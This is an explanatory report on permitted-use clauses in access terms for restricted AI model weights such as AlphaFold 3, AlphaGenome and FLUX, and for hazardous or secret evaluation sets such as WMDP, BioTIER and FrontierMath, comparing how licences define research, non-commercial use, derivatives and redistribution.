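# Permitted-use clauses in access terms for restricted AI model weights and sensitive evaluation data

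## What is a permitted-use clause, and why are some models and test sets restricted?

A permitted-use clause is the part of a licence or access agreement that states what the recipient may use the material for. The provider is the party that grants access, and the recipient is the person or institution that receives it. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers attach these clauses to models they share only with approved people and to test questions they keep out of public view. Custodians of health records and genetic data have long used similar clauses, and some of the best evidence on how they work comes from that field.

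### From request to download

AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of biological molecules. Anyone can download its code, but the code cannot make predictions without a separate file of trained parameters, which researchers must request. On the request form, applicants enter a work email address, a Google account, their name and country, and the name and website of a non-commercial organisation. According to Boston University's guide for its researchers, the second page has one question, about whether the applicant intends to give colleagues access to the parameters, for instance on a shared computing cluster. The university tells its researchers to answer no, and each of them downloads a personal copy. The last page covers the terms. After submitting the form, the applicant waits between a few hours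 and a few days for an email with a link to the file, which is about a gigabyte.

The promise to use the parameters for a particular purpose is easy to miss, because neither of the first two pages has a box for describing a project. The recipient makes the promise by accepting the terms of use, which limit the parameters to non-commercial work at a non-commercial organisation. The form therefore mostly helps Google check who the applicant is, and Google relies on the applicant's word about the purpose. Google does have some means of following up. Each file carries an identifier unique to the request, and Google DeepMind warns applicants that Google may keep records of the request and the download to investigate violations.

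### Weights, hosted models and test sets

The parameters in that file are model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights and code to run them can use the model without the provider. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on additional data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions adapting a model to a minority language or to legal drafting as typical uses. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuned models and datasets of a model's outputs are both derivatives, meaning things that a recipient makes from the restricted material.

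Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, and they get back only the answers. The provider can log every request and close accounts.

Developers and outside researchers measure and compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Sensitive evaluation data are test questions, answers or related material that a provider withholds because the material is hazardous or because publishing it would spoil the test.

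### Four reasons to restrict

Safety researchers most often cite misuse as the reason for restricting access. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describe a tool that helps vaccine developers by predicting how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Someone who wanted to cause harm could use the same predictions to design a more dangerous variant. Test sets can carry the same risk. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends free access to the portion labelled "permit" but continued limits on content about high-consequence select agents (pathogens and toxins under special US controls), even for verified researchers. A clause against misuse has to cover the recipient's actual project. It also has to prohibit onward transfer, because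 one careless copy can give access to people who were never screened. Such a clause is also the hardest to check before granting access. *BioTIER* lists the difficulty of verifying intent, as opposed to identity, among the obstacles to tiered access.

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score and makes it misleading. A recipient with no bad intentions can do as much damage by posting the questions in a public code repository, where a later web crawl collects them, as one who trains on them deliberately. The clause therefore has to ban both training and republication, whatever the motive. Because training a model is research, permission to use a test set "for research" gives little protection against contamination.

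Some restrictions protect the privacy of the patients or volunteers whom the data describe, who take no part in the agreement. Lawmakers have sometimes required a permitted-use clause for that reason. Louisiana State University's summary *HIPAA Data Use Agreement* explains that under HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, researchers who want certain partly anonymised records must sign an agreement. It must list specific permitted uses, consistent with the purpose of the disclosure, and identify who may use the data. It cannot authorise the recipient to do anything that would break the rules if the provider did it. Privacy can also be a reason to restrict models, and Carter and Butchello note that experts have recommended managing access to models trained on human genome data.

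Protecting a commercial advantage requires a different kind of restriction. Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available* reports that the company justified first releasing the model only through a web server as a way to support research while protecting its commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, builds on the model. A provider in that position bans commercial use and the training of rival models. Such a clause does very little to prevent misuse. A non-commercial condition does not prohibit a university scientist from designing a toxin for no payment, but it excludes a drug company with excellent biosecurity.

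Providers often have several of these reasons. According to Carter and Butchello, companies that tier access to their biological models often consider security and potential misuse as well as their business. This makes it hard to infer a provider's motives from a clause's wording, and a clause that serves one purpose well may do little for another.

### What access terms fix

Access terms set the purposes for which material may be used, who may use it, where, for how long, and what users may pass on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), which govern the weights of a model that predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes, are one example.

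Eligible users are universities, non-profit bodies, research institutes, educational and government bodies, and journalists. Companies may not use the model, even for non-commercial work. Eligible users may use it only for non-commercial purposes, and Google separately bans clinical use and most training of other models. The document excludes residents of embargoed countries but does not require recipients to keep the file on a particular computer or use particular security measures. It sets no end date, but Google may terminate the right to use the model at any time, and the recipient must then delete every copy in their possession or control.

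A recipient of the AlphaGenome weights may give them to another non-commercial organisation, along with a copy of the terms and a notice file. The same conditions apply to derivatives, which Google defines to include a new model trained on AlphaGenome's outputs to perform similarly, a technique called distillation. AlphaFold 3's terms are stricter and allow recipients to share the parameters only inside their own organisation.

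People who run secure platforms for health data use a similar scheme, the Five Safes, which covers people, projects, data, settings and outputs. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes it for hazardous biological data in trusted research environments, secure computing platforms where approved users analyse data without taking it away. "Projects" corresponds to purpose and "settings" to place. "Outputs" partly covers what recipients may pass on, and the platform's staff enforce it with an output check, in which they inspect files before they leave the platform. The scheme has no heading for duration.

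These elements can partly substitute for one another. A vaguely worded purpose does less harm when the recipient works on the provider's platform than when they have their own copy of the files, so judging a permitted-use clause requires reading the terms around it.

### Licence, policy and agreement

A permitted-use clause can appear in several kinds of document, and its legal basis depends on which. One kind is a licence, which is permission from someone who holds rights in a thing. The Turing Way, a community handbook on data science, describes a model licence as governing the use and redistribution of the model and the distribution of its derivatives. Developers usually offer such a licence to anyone, without an application. Many of these licences contain a prohibited-use list, which bans specific uses and allows all others unless another term forbids them. The list in one of the Responsible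 AI Licences (RAIL), a family that began in 2019, has thirteen entries, from harming minors to giving medical advice. Anyone who redistributes the model or a derivative under that licence must impose at least the same restrictions.

To license something, a licensor must hold the right to do so. The Turing Way calls it an open question whether copyright covers model weights, because US law protects human authorship and weights may count as the product of an automated process. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) also finds no agreement on whether, or under what conditions, standard open-source licences can govern weights.

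An acceptable-use policy is a provider's rules for customers of a service. It too tends to be a list of prohibitions, and the provider can usually revise it as new problems appear. It works mainly because the provider can refuse service, so it suits hosted access but is weak for downloads.

An access agreement consists of terms that a named recipient accepts before receiving restricted material. It may be called a licence, data use agreement or material transfer agreement. In 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defined a data use agreement as the document that sets the conditions under which a provider will supply nonpublic data and a recipient will "receive and use" them. HHS treats a change of purpose, like a change of parties, as a substantive change to the agreement. The obligation comes from the recipient's promise, so it depends less on who owns the material.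 Recipients can accept by signing or clicking. Carter and Butchello suggest signatures for higher-risk biological tools and report that the field has no standard templates.

Real documents mix these forms. The AlphaGenome terms bind anyone who uses the weights, whether or not they have signed anything, and combine contractual promises with a list of prohibitions. They also grant a licence to "any intellectual property rights we have", which leaves open whether Google has any such rights in the weights.

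### Why a copy is harder to govern

Bengio and colleagues place the ways of releasing a model on a scale, from models that outsiders cannot use, through apps and APIs, to weights that anyone may download. Weights that go only to approved recipients fall between APIs and open downloads, but as with open downloads, the provider no longer has technical control of the copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access. A provider who releases weights to the public permanently loses these tools. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix.

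Both works describe public release, so they apply only partly to restricted release. A provider with two hundred approved recipients knows who they are, has their agreement to the terms, and may be able to trace a leaked file by its identifier. It permanently loses control, as AISI describes, only if a recipient leaks the model. But as with open weights, the provider does not see what anyone in a recipient's own laboratory does with the model.

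Carter and Butchello propose sorting biological AI tools into four levels by potential for misuse and setting separate access conditions for the full model and for an API with oversight.

| Level of risk | Full model, with limits on sharing | Access through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | All users | All users |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
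| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Above the lowest level, the checks on an applicant are exactly one step less strict if the provider hosts the model instead of offering it for download. The provider can ask for less beforehand because it can monitor queries, and even a simple count of requests per user can flag unusual activity. Carter and Butchello want the provider to check a specific project only when an applicant seeks to download the riskiest tools, using evidence such as grant documents or a call to one of the applicant's colleagues. AlphaFold 3's form, which asks for an institutional address and website, resembles their level 2 checks, although they do not assign the model a level.

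Providers release copies of models because hosting has drawbacks. AISI points out that some safety research needs the weights, and that users who run a model privately send no data to its developer and don't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw it. A hosted version may also do less. According to the code repository for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the public AlphaFold server handles fewer small molecules and chemical modifications than the downloadable model.

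When a recipient holds a copy, much depends on the permitted-use clause. Whether the clause has any effect depends on what it excludes, whether the provider would notice a breach, and whether a discovered breach has consequences. A catch-all clause lists purposes so broad that almost any use by an approved recipient fits them. Without logs, a provider has to rely on leaks, publications and informants to detect a breach, or on an audit right, a term that lets it inspect how the recipient has used, stored or deleted the material. As for consequences, Google can order a recipient to delete AlphaGenome, but the deletion takes place on the recipient's machines, and the terms give Google no right to inspect them.

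## How do the terms for restricted model weights define what is permitted?

Developers define the permitted use of weights in four main ways. They state a purpose and grant nothing beyond it, limit access to a class of user, publish a list of prohibited uses, or decide requests one at a time. Most terms combine several of these, and the combination largely determines what happens when a recipient wants to use the weights in a way the drafters never considered.

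Five sets of terms show the range. Google DeepMind wrote the terms for AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome. NVIDIA (2025), the chip maker, licenses some models for internal scientific research. Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, has a research licence, and Black Forest Labs, a start-up that makes image generators, has a non-commercial licence for its FLUX models. These providers differ widely in how closely they vet recipients. Google reviews each request for AlphaFold 3, whereas a user requesting *FLUX.1 dev* shares contact details and clicks "Agree" on the download page, so the restrictions on FLUX depend almost entirely on the wording of its licence.

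### Four drafting methods

NVIDIA's licence is the clearest example of terms that state a permitted purpose. Recipients may use and modify the model "for the sole purpose of Your internal, scientific research and development", and only outside a production environment (systems in live use). The licence grants no other rights by implication. Any organisation, including a company, may accept these terms. The introductory paragraph is looser than the grant, because it omits the word "scientific" and confirms that recipients may use the models for "any non-production efforts to develop new technologies".

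Mistral AI also states a purpose but defines it more narrowly. Use must be for personal, scientific or academic research, and must be non-profit, non-commercial and not connected, even indirectly, to commercial activities or business operations. The definition expressly excludes use by a company's employees and contractors in their daily tasks, and any test or proof of concept intended to generate revenue.

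Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* defines "non-commercial" much more broadly than Google's terms for AlphaGenome, which exclude companies whatever their purpose. The FLUX definition includes hobby projects, private entertainment, charitable work by charities, and testing or non-commercial research by for-profit companies, as long as nobody receives payment arising from the use of the model.

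That exclusion defines permission by class of user. Google grants eligible AlphaGenome users a broad right to "access, use and modify" the model, and a university does not have to show that its project counts as research. Journalism is the one exception to the ban on commercial activity, so a newspaper that sells subscriptions apparently qualifies when it is reporting. AlphaFold 3 also limits access to a class of eligible users, and it requires individual approval as well.

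Google DeepMind and Black Forest Labs narrow what they permit by adding a list of prohibited uses to their other conditions. Users of AlphaGenome may not mislead people about where its predictions came from, or use it to make decisions that affect a person's rights or well-being. Users of FLUX may not apply it to military work, surveillance or biometric processing, even if they are unpaid, and the ban on surveillance also covers pure research.

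Case-by-case approval can apply to a person or to a use. Google approves people for access to AlphaFold 3. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs require anyone whose use falls outside the standard licence to request a separate licence, which each company may grant at its sole discretion. In practice, that discretion may involve little review. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* announcement (June 2025) introduced a portal where businesses can buy a commercial licence "with only a few clicks".

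### A use that nobody foresaw

Suppose a museum run as a charity wants to use an image model to fill in the missing parts of a damaged mural and project the result onto the wall for visitors. These licences were probably not written with that kind of use in mind.

Under a positive purpose like NVIDIA's, the museum starts without permission and has to fit its plan into the definition. It would have to argue that conservation is scientific research and that a public exhibition is not production. NVIDIA also bans using the model to generate works "for sale or distribution", which may or may not include a projection. The method is cautious, but only as cautious as its key word is narrow: had NVIDIA written "research and innovation", the museum would have an easy case. (How broad a purpose can become before it excludes almost nothing is a separate question.)

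If Google had released the model on AlphaGenome's terms, the museum would probably have permission, because it is a non-profit body and the exhibition makes no money. Permission based on the class of user doesn't depend on whether the idea is new. A university could therefore also pursue an unforeseen and harmful idea, unless one of the prohibitions happened to cover it. AlphaGenome's ban on "dangerous, illegal or malicious activities" could cover such an idea, though it leaves the recipient to decide what is dangerous.

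If the terms only list prohibited uses, the museum may go ahead, because the list doesn't mention murals. The provider bears the whole risk of failing to foresee a use. Such a list is reasonable for a provider that wants wide adoption and can name the few uses it fears, but it seems a poor choice for a model whose dangers the developer does not yet understand.

The terms of the FLUX licence conflict in the museum's case. They permit charitable use by charities, then add "for clarity" that a use with an impact on end users does not count. It is unclear whether a visitor looking at a wall is an end user. The museum could write to Black Forest Labs for a separate licence. Individual approval has an advantage here because someone can look at the facts and answer, but it takes time on both sides and works only if the recipient notices the doubt and asks.

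### Responsible AI licences and their lists

Most of the evidence on how developers write prohibited-use lists comes from Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), introduced earlier. Developers mostly use these licences for weights that anyone can download, so they provide less evidence about how approved recipients behave. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorts 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all of the licences restrict discrimination, disinformation and illegal use, but only some restrict military or medical uses. Nearly every clause simply prohibits something, although a few have exceptions, such as one that bans unaccredited medical advice but allows internal research under independent oversight.

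The name of a RAIL licence shows whether its list of prohibited uses is the only limit. An OpenRAIL licence permits any use, modification or distribution that is not on the list, provided that the recipient passes the list on. A ResearchRAIL licence also limits use to research, so it prohibits any non-research use, even one that is not on the list.

A second study suggests why lists of prohibited uses miss some harms. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 licences that developers had made with an online generator, which has ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Users least often selected the clauses about activities that risk death or bodily harm. The researchers think this was because such outcomes are hard to imagine for a text generator, and that robotics may change the pattern. If they are right, a list mostly records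 the harms its developer could imagine at release. The developer may be unable to correct it later for people who already have the model. For example, ByteDance's 2024 CreativeML Open RAIL++-M licence grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence, subject to its restrictions.

In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues found 41,700 repositories under RAIL licences on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. That was 24.0% of the 174,163 repositories that had any licence, up from 1% in September 2022. Their May 2025 count covers about 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL licences accounted for 12.1% and conventional open-source licences for 61.5%.

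McDuff and colleagues describe this as increasing adoption, but only the number of models rose, not the share. If the percentage is a share of licensed models, the only reading that fits the figures, roughly 78,000 models were under RAIL licences, nearly twice as many as in January 2024. Their share fell by half because the number of other licensed models grew faster. The comparison is somewhat rough because the earlier count listed Meta's Llama 2 licence separately, while the later one included all licences with behavioural restrictions as RAIL.

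More than a million of the models in the 2025 count had no licence. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang et al., 2026) found that over a third of the components it studied from software built on language models had no declared licence. It still found that AI-specific licences were prevalent on Hugging Face, but it gives no newer overall share for RAIL.

### AlphaFold 3, from the form to the shared cluster

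Google grants or refuses each request for the AlphaFold 3 parameters at its "sole discretion", and Google DeepMind lists no grounds for refusal on the form. An applicant whose institution has no public website can offer a LinkedIn page or a company listing as proof that the institution exists. Since Google DeepMind doesn't ask for a project description on the form, a recipient can presumably start another project without asking Google again.

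After approval, four rules do most of the work:

- Recipients may use the parameters only if they received them directly from Google.
- They may not use the parameters or the predictions in connection with commercial activities, including research on behalf of a company.
- They may not use the predictions to train a model for biomolecular structure prediction similar to AlphaFold 3.
- They may not share the parameters, except within their own organisation and in accordance with the full terms.

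As the form states it, the ban on training with AlphaFold 3's predicted structures covers only models that predict structures, so a chemist could use them to train a model that estimates how soluble a molecule is. AlphaGenome's ban covers all machine-learning training except what the terms expressly permit.

The rules on direct receipt and internal sharing are hard to reconcile. A doctoral student who copies the file from a colleague keeps it within the organisation but does not receive it directly from Google. This matters for university computing centres, which run shared computing clusters and would normally keep one copy of the file for all users. In their guides, the centres interpret the same terms quite differently.

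The University of Hong Kong tells every user to request and download a personal copy of the weights, and says this is necessary to comply with the terms. It also tells them to answer "No" when the form asks about giving colleagues access. Arizona State University stopped keeping the weights in a central location, citing the terms. Monash University supplies the software without the weights so that users have to deal with the legal limits themselves. A centre at Oregon State University gives users access once they have forwarded Google's approval email to its staff.

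Other centres do provide a shared copy. According to HMS Research Computing's *Using AlphaFold 3 on O2*, Harvard Medical School has permission to host the weights on its cluster, but users must first attest to Google's terms. Michigan State University's computing institute, ICER, lets users either get a personal copy from Google or use an institutional copy after acknowledging the terms, according to its *AlphaFold3* guide.

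Clemson University goes furthest, telling users in its guide that the parameters are now public under an "updated policy" and including them in the software on its cluster, with no separate request needed. This conflicts with Google's form and Google DeepMind's code repository, which both require users to request the parameters and receive them directly from Google. Clemson may have confused the parameters with the source code, whose licence did change. The repository now offers the code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, although the request form still describes the code as non-commercial.

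Harvard's arrangement suggests that Google will allow central hosting if a university asks. The form gives a centrally managed cluster as an example of sharing with colleagues, so Google evidently anticipated this. Universities that insist on personal copies may be stricter than Google requires, but an administrator who has only the form to go on has good reason to be careful. None of these guides can show what users actually do with the file.

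### Which version applies

The purposes a recipient has agreed to also depend on the version of the terms. Google last modified the AlphaGenome terms on 10 December 2025 and can change them by posting a new version. Changes generally take effect after 14 days, or immediately if they concern functionality or are made for legal reasons. A recipient who disagrees with a change must stop using the model. NVIDIA's licence is dated April 2025, and Mistral AI's is undated.

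FLUX is the messiest case. The original 2024 text is Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, which the company updated to version 1.1 in June 2025. The license had reached version 2.0 by November 2025, when the company released FLUX.2 [dev], according to the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry. Version 2.1, the newest, covers all models named "FLUX.x [dev]", where x is a version number, a description that also fits FLUX.1 [dev].

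It is less clear whether version 2.1 binds someone who downloaded FLUX.1 [dev] in 2024. Under the original text, no change is binding unless both sides sign it. An early recipient can therefore argue that the purposes permitted in 2024 still apply, at least until Black Forest Labs uses its right to terminate the licence on notice. The company left the signature requirement out of version 2.1.

The versions differ on whether users may sell the images they make. In the 2024 licence, Black Forest Labs allowed commercial use of outputs in one clause, but defined a non-commercial purpose as one that brings in no payment from "the model or its output". In *Licence v-1.1 removes "commercial outputs" line* (2025), the Hugging Face user Dodome pointed out that version 1.1 no longer contained the express permission, although the company still promised it on the model's own page. Another user replied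 that the new definition of a non-commercial purpose no longer mentioned outputs, but that income from selling an image might still "arise from" using the model. The company's announcement had listed four changes to the licence, none of them about outputs.

Version 2.1 restores the permission, "except as expressly prohibited herein", but the restrictions still prohibit commercial use of "any data produced by the FLUX Model". An image is data that the model produced, so on a strict reading the prohibition cancels the permission. It is more sensible to read "Outputs" and "data" as different things, but the definitions don't support that reading. Black Forest Labs most likely intends to allow sales, since it put the sentence back.

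### Fine-tuned models, outputs and colleagues

A limit on the original weights achieves little if the recipient can fine-tune them and treat the result as a new model, or if someone can train a substitute on the outputs. The five sets of terms handle these cases differently.

| Terms | Fine-tuned models | Outputs | Colleagues in the same institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AlphaFold 3 | Not mentioned on the request form | Recipients may publish them under Google's output terms; no training of similar models | Sharing allowed within the organisation, subject to the terms |
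| Google DeepMind, AlphaGenome | Recipients may share them for non-commercial use | Recipients may publish them with a notice; non-commercial use only | Sharing allowed, as with any other non-commercial organisation |
| NVIDIA | The recipient owns them but may not distribute or deploy them | No ownership claim; no use of the model to make works for sale or distribution | One licence can cover the whole legal entity, including affiliates |
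| Mistral AI | Recipients may share them; research only | Research only | Sharing allowed; each person gets a licence directly from Mistral AI |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX v2.1 | Recipients may share them for non-commercial purposes | Commercial use allowed, subject to the conflict described above; no training of competing models | Sharing allowed; each person gets a licence directly from the company |

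NVIDIA's rule on fine-tuned models is the strictest here. A recipient owns the models it fine-tunes but can't give them to anyone outside its own legal entity, which NVIDIA defines to include every organisation under common control. A corporate group with laboratories in ten countries can therefore count as one recipient, while two university groups writing a paper together are normally separate entities and may not share a fine-tuned model.

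Google's definition of AlphaGenome derivatives is the widest and includes distilled models. RAIL licences contain nearly the same wording. Google also lets recipients modify the model and distribute derivatives, so it seems to permit distillation as long as the new model stays under the same non-commercial conditions. However, the summary at the top of the terms bans training except where "expressly permitted", and no clause names distillation as permitted, so a cautious laboratory would ask Google before distilling the model.

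NVIDIA's terms leave unclear whether a model trained on its model's outputs counts as a derivative. They define derivatives to include modifications and "works based on the Model", but exclude outputs. A team that trained a new model on a large set of outputs could argue that the new model contains none of NVIDIA's material, so the ban on distribution does not apply to it. NVIDIA could answer that the new model is a work based on the old one. Black Forest Labs avoids this dispute by prohibiting the use of outputs to train, fine-tune or distil a competing model.

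Mistral AI applies the research limit to every output. A user may not put a paragraph the model wrote into a sales brochure, for example, even though the company claims no ownership of it. The restriction is weaker once the text reaches someone who never accepted the licence, because Mistral AI doesn't require users to label outputs. Google requires anyone who publishes AlphaGenome predictions to give conspicuous notice that its output terms apply, and it supplies a sample notice under which readers agree to those terms by using the information.

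### When a company pays for university research

The five sets of terms differ on whether a researcher may use a restricted model in a university project that a company pays for. Words like "research" and "non-commercial" are easy to apply to a student's thesis or a company's product, but hard to apply to such a project. Industry funding is common enough that drafters ought to expect this case.

Whether a company-funded laboratory may use AlphaFold 3 depends on whether it is doing research "on behalf of" the company. If the company chose the question and will receive the results, it almost certainly is. That seems less likely if the company made an unrestricted donation to the department. A studentship that a company funds in return for an early look at the findings falls between these cases, and the form gives no guidance on it. Monash advises users to seek legal advice if their project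 "has, or may have, commercial interests", which is sensible but demanding for a doctoral student who wants to run one prediction.

AlphaGenome's terms also use the phrase "on behalf of", but they add a more useful test. A recipient may not use the model in a way that gives a commercial organisation any rights in the weights, the outputs or their derivatives. Google makes an exception for rights that a company obtains indirectly through a scientific publication, an open-source release or journalism. A sponsored project therefore breaks the terms if its contract gives the company a licence to the predictions. The project passes this test if the laboratory publishes everything and the company has only the same access as other readers, although the company's control over the research could still mean that the work is done "on behalf of" the company.

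NVIDIA's terms would let the sponsoring company do the research itself, so the source of the money hardly matters. The word "internal" is a problem, though, because work that a laboratory does to order for a sponsor may not count as the laboratory's own internal research. In any case, the laboratory could not give the sponsor a fine-tuned model.

Black Forest Labs excludes any use of FLUX that brings "direct or indirect payment arising from the use" of the model. A grant for a project built around FLUX could be such a payment. On this reading, a company could not pay a university to run an experiment with FLUX, but it could run the same experiment in its own laboratory, because it would receive no payment and the terms permit non-commercial research by for-profit entities. Black Forest Labs is unlikely to have intended this result, and could prevent it by stating that research funding does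 not count as payment.

Mistral AI's wording is the least favourable to the laboratory. It prohibits even research with no commercial aim if the work is "indirectly connected" to a company's business, and companies usually fund research because of such a connection. A university contracts office can check AlphaGenome's condition on rights by reading the sponsorship agreement, but under Mistral AI's licence it would have to decide how remote a commercial connection must be to fall outside the restriction. None of the licence's examples concerns a research grant.

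## How do the terms for sensitive evaluation data define what is permitted?

Terms for hazardous test sets mainly have to prevent disclosure, while terms for secret test questions mainly have to prevent training on them. A stranger who reads a secret mathematics problem does no damage, but a respected laboratory that trains a model on it can make the test worthless. With hazardous material, disclosure to a stranger is usually the greater risk.

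Providers publish much less about access to test sets than about access to weights. The published terms are often only one or two sentences at the end of a paper, although a provider may send fuller terms to the people it approves.

### Five hazardous test sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to measure a model's hazardous knowledge. Researchers also use it to test unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove particular knowledge. An unlearning method needs examples of what the model should forget. For biology, these are collections of scientific papers called the WMDP-Bio forget corpora. Two non-profit organisations, the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, share them on request.

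On the opening page of SecureBio's request form, applicants enter a name, an email address, all institutional affiliations and the names of all collaborators who may have access. Academics must include their principal investigator, but an applicant with no affiliation can type "N/A". By requesting the corpora, applicants agree not to distribute them beyond the listed collaborators without explicit permission. The page describes the corpora as a way to test unlearning, but it doesn't limit recipients to that use or require them to state their plans. It instructs applicants to email if the files have not arrived within 24 hours, which leaves little time to check anyone's background.

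SecureBio also developed the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supported the work, offers the test to "safety teams, regulatory bodies, and academic researchers working on AI-bio safety". This limits who can use the test but barely limits what they can use it for. A company's safety team could apparently use the questions to measure a finished model, build a filter or compare a dozen experimental versions.

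The refusal benchmark *BioTIER* requires more of its recipients. It offers its data on "reasonable request" to organisations with a track record in AI safety research, and invites access requests for "legitimate model evaluation". A new laboratory would fail the first condition even if its project were excellent. The second condition names a purpose, but "legitimate" adds little without a definition.

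*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical details when the request is disguised, gives the fullest conditions. Anyone can have the scoring rules, the code and redacted scenarios. Applicants for the unredacted prompts should specify their research purpose, intended use, data-handling plan and affiliation. If approved, they should agree not to redistribute the material, use it for "capability enhancement" or reproduce sensitive content in public. They may receive only the part that their stated purpose requires. This is a plan for handling requests, and the actual agreement may be stricter or looser.

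*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gives the least detail about permitted use. The benchmark has 107 biology tasks for AI agents, 46 of which conceal a hazard, for example in an attached protein sequence. The team published two examples and keeps the full set "under restricted access", citing accepted practice in biosecurity research. The paper offers the benchmark as a tool for model developers but does not specify who qualifies for the full set or what they may do with it.

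| Test material | Who qualifies | Purpose to declare | Redistribution | Training | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio forget corpora (form's opening page) | No class of user specified; applicants list affiliations and collaborators | None | Only to listed collaborators, unless SecureBio permits more | No condition | No condition |
| Virology Capabilities Test (funder's announcement) | Safety teams, regulators and academics working on AI-bio safety | None | No condition | No condition | No condition |
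| *BioTIER* | Organisations with a track record in AI safety research | "Legitimate model evaluation" | No condition | No condition | No condition |
| *BioDisclose* | No class of user specified; applicants give their affiliation | Research purpose and intended use | Banned | Banned if it enhances capabilities | No sensitive content |
| *BioSecBench-Refusal* | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

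These arrangements can be compared with a draft policy on human research data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and oversees access to much of the resulting data. Under the draft, a repository would not count as "controlled-access" if it only required users to register or gave non-binding guidance on use (NIH, 2025). At a minimum, it would have to review each request in advance, authenticate the applicant's identity, apply a recognised security standard and restrict sharing with certain countries. The policy would not apply to AI test sets, but none of the five sets' providers publicly promises to do all of this. *BioDisclose* comes closest, with its review of purposes and its data-handling plan.

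Granting access based on who the users are, rather than what they plan to do, is practical because intent is so hard to verify. But the approved organisations include AI developers, where a safety team's colleagues may be working to make the same model better at biology. A condition on who may use the data does not stop the safety team from sharing its results with those colleagues.

### Clauses that would forbid the test itself

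The obvious things to prohibit with hazardous material are redistribution, training and publication. Each prohibition may not work as intended if the drafter doesn't consider how people use a test.

Testing a hosted model means sending it the prompts, so the company that runs the model receives a copy. *BioTIER* tested 52 models from 10 developers on 542 prompts, and many of those models are available only as hosted services. A ban on redistribution, read literally, would prohibit such testing. NIH applies this literal reading to genomic data and treats entering controlled-access data into a public AI tool as a forbidden transfer. A test provider can't do the same, because the prompts are meant to be given to models. A workable clause would permit recipients to send prompts to named services, preferably under settings that prevent the company from keeping the prompts or training on them.

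A ban on training would make the WMDP-Bio forget corpora useless, because unlearning methods typically work by further training. This training makes the model worse at the material, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same papers would make it better. *BioDisclose*'s ban on "capability enhancement" is more sensible because it depends on what the training does to the model. But it is unclear whether the ban covers training a filter to recognise dangerous requests, which enhances the filter's capability for a protective purpose. Zhu and colleagues list "safeguard auditing" among the intended uses of their benchmark but do not mention building safeguards, so a careful recipient would ask before training one.

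Restrictions on publication need to cover results as well as questions. *BioTIER* reports that most of the 52 models answered every dangerous prompt on one theme, which it calls only "CA-1" for safety reasons. Naming the theme would tell a malicious reader where safeguards are weakest, even if no test question were revealed. The models' answers can also be more dangerous than the prompts, so Zhu and colleagues grade responses by how much they disclose. The team will generally share refusals and general explanations after routine screening, may redact partial technical detail, and keeps complete procedures out of the unrestricted release. A clause that protects only "the dataset" would not cover these responses, because the recipient generates them.

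### FrontierMath and the company that owned the questions

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems announced in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Its access terms exist to protect the test from contamination. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email or put them into online editors. Many outsiders assumed that no AI company could see the questions.

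On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support. The arrangement drew strong criticism the following month, including from people who had contributed problems without knowing who was paying.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had both the problems and their solutions, except for a hold-out set that the tester keeps back for independent checks. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with others. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement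 and received before the o3 launch.

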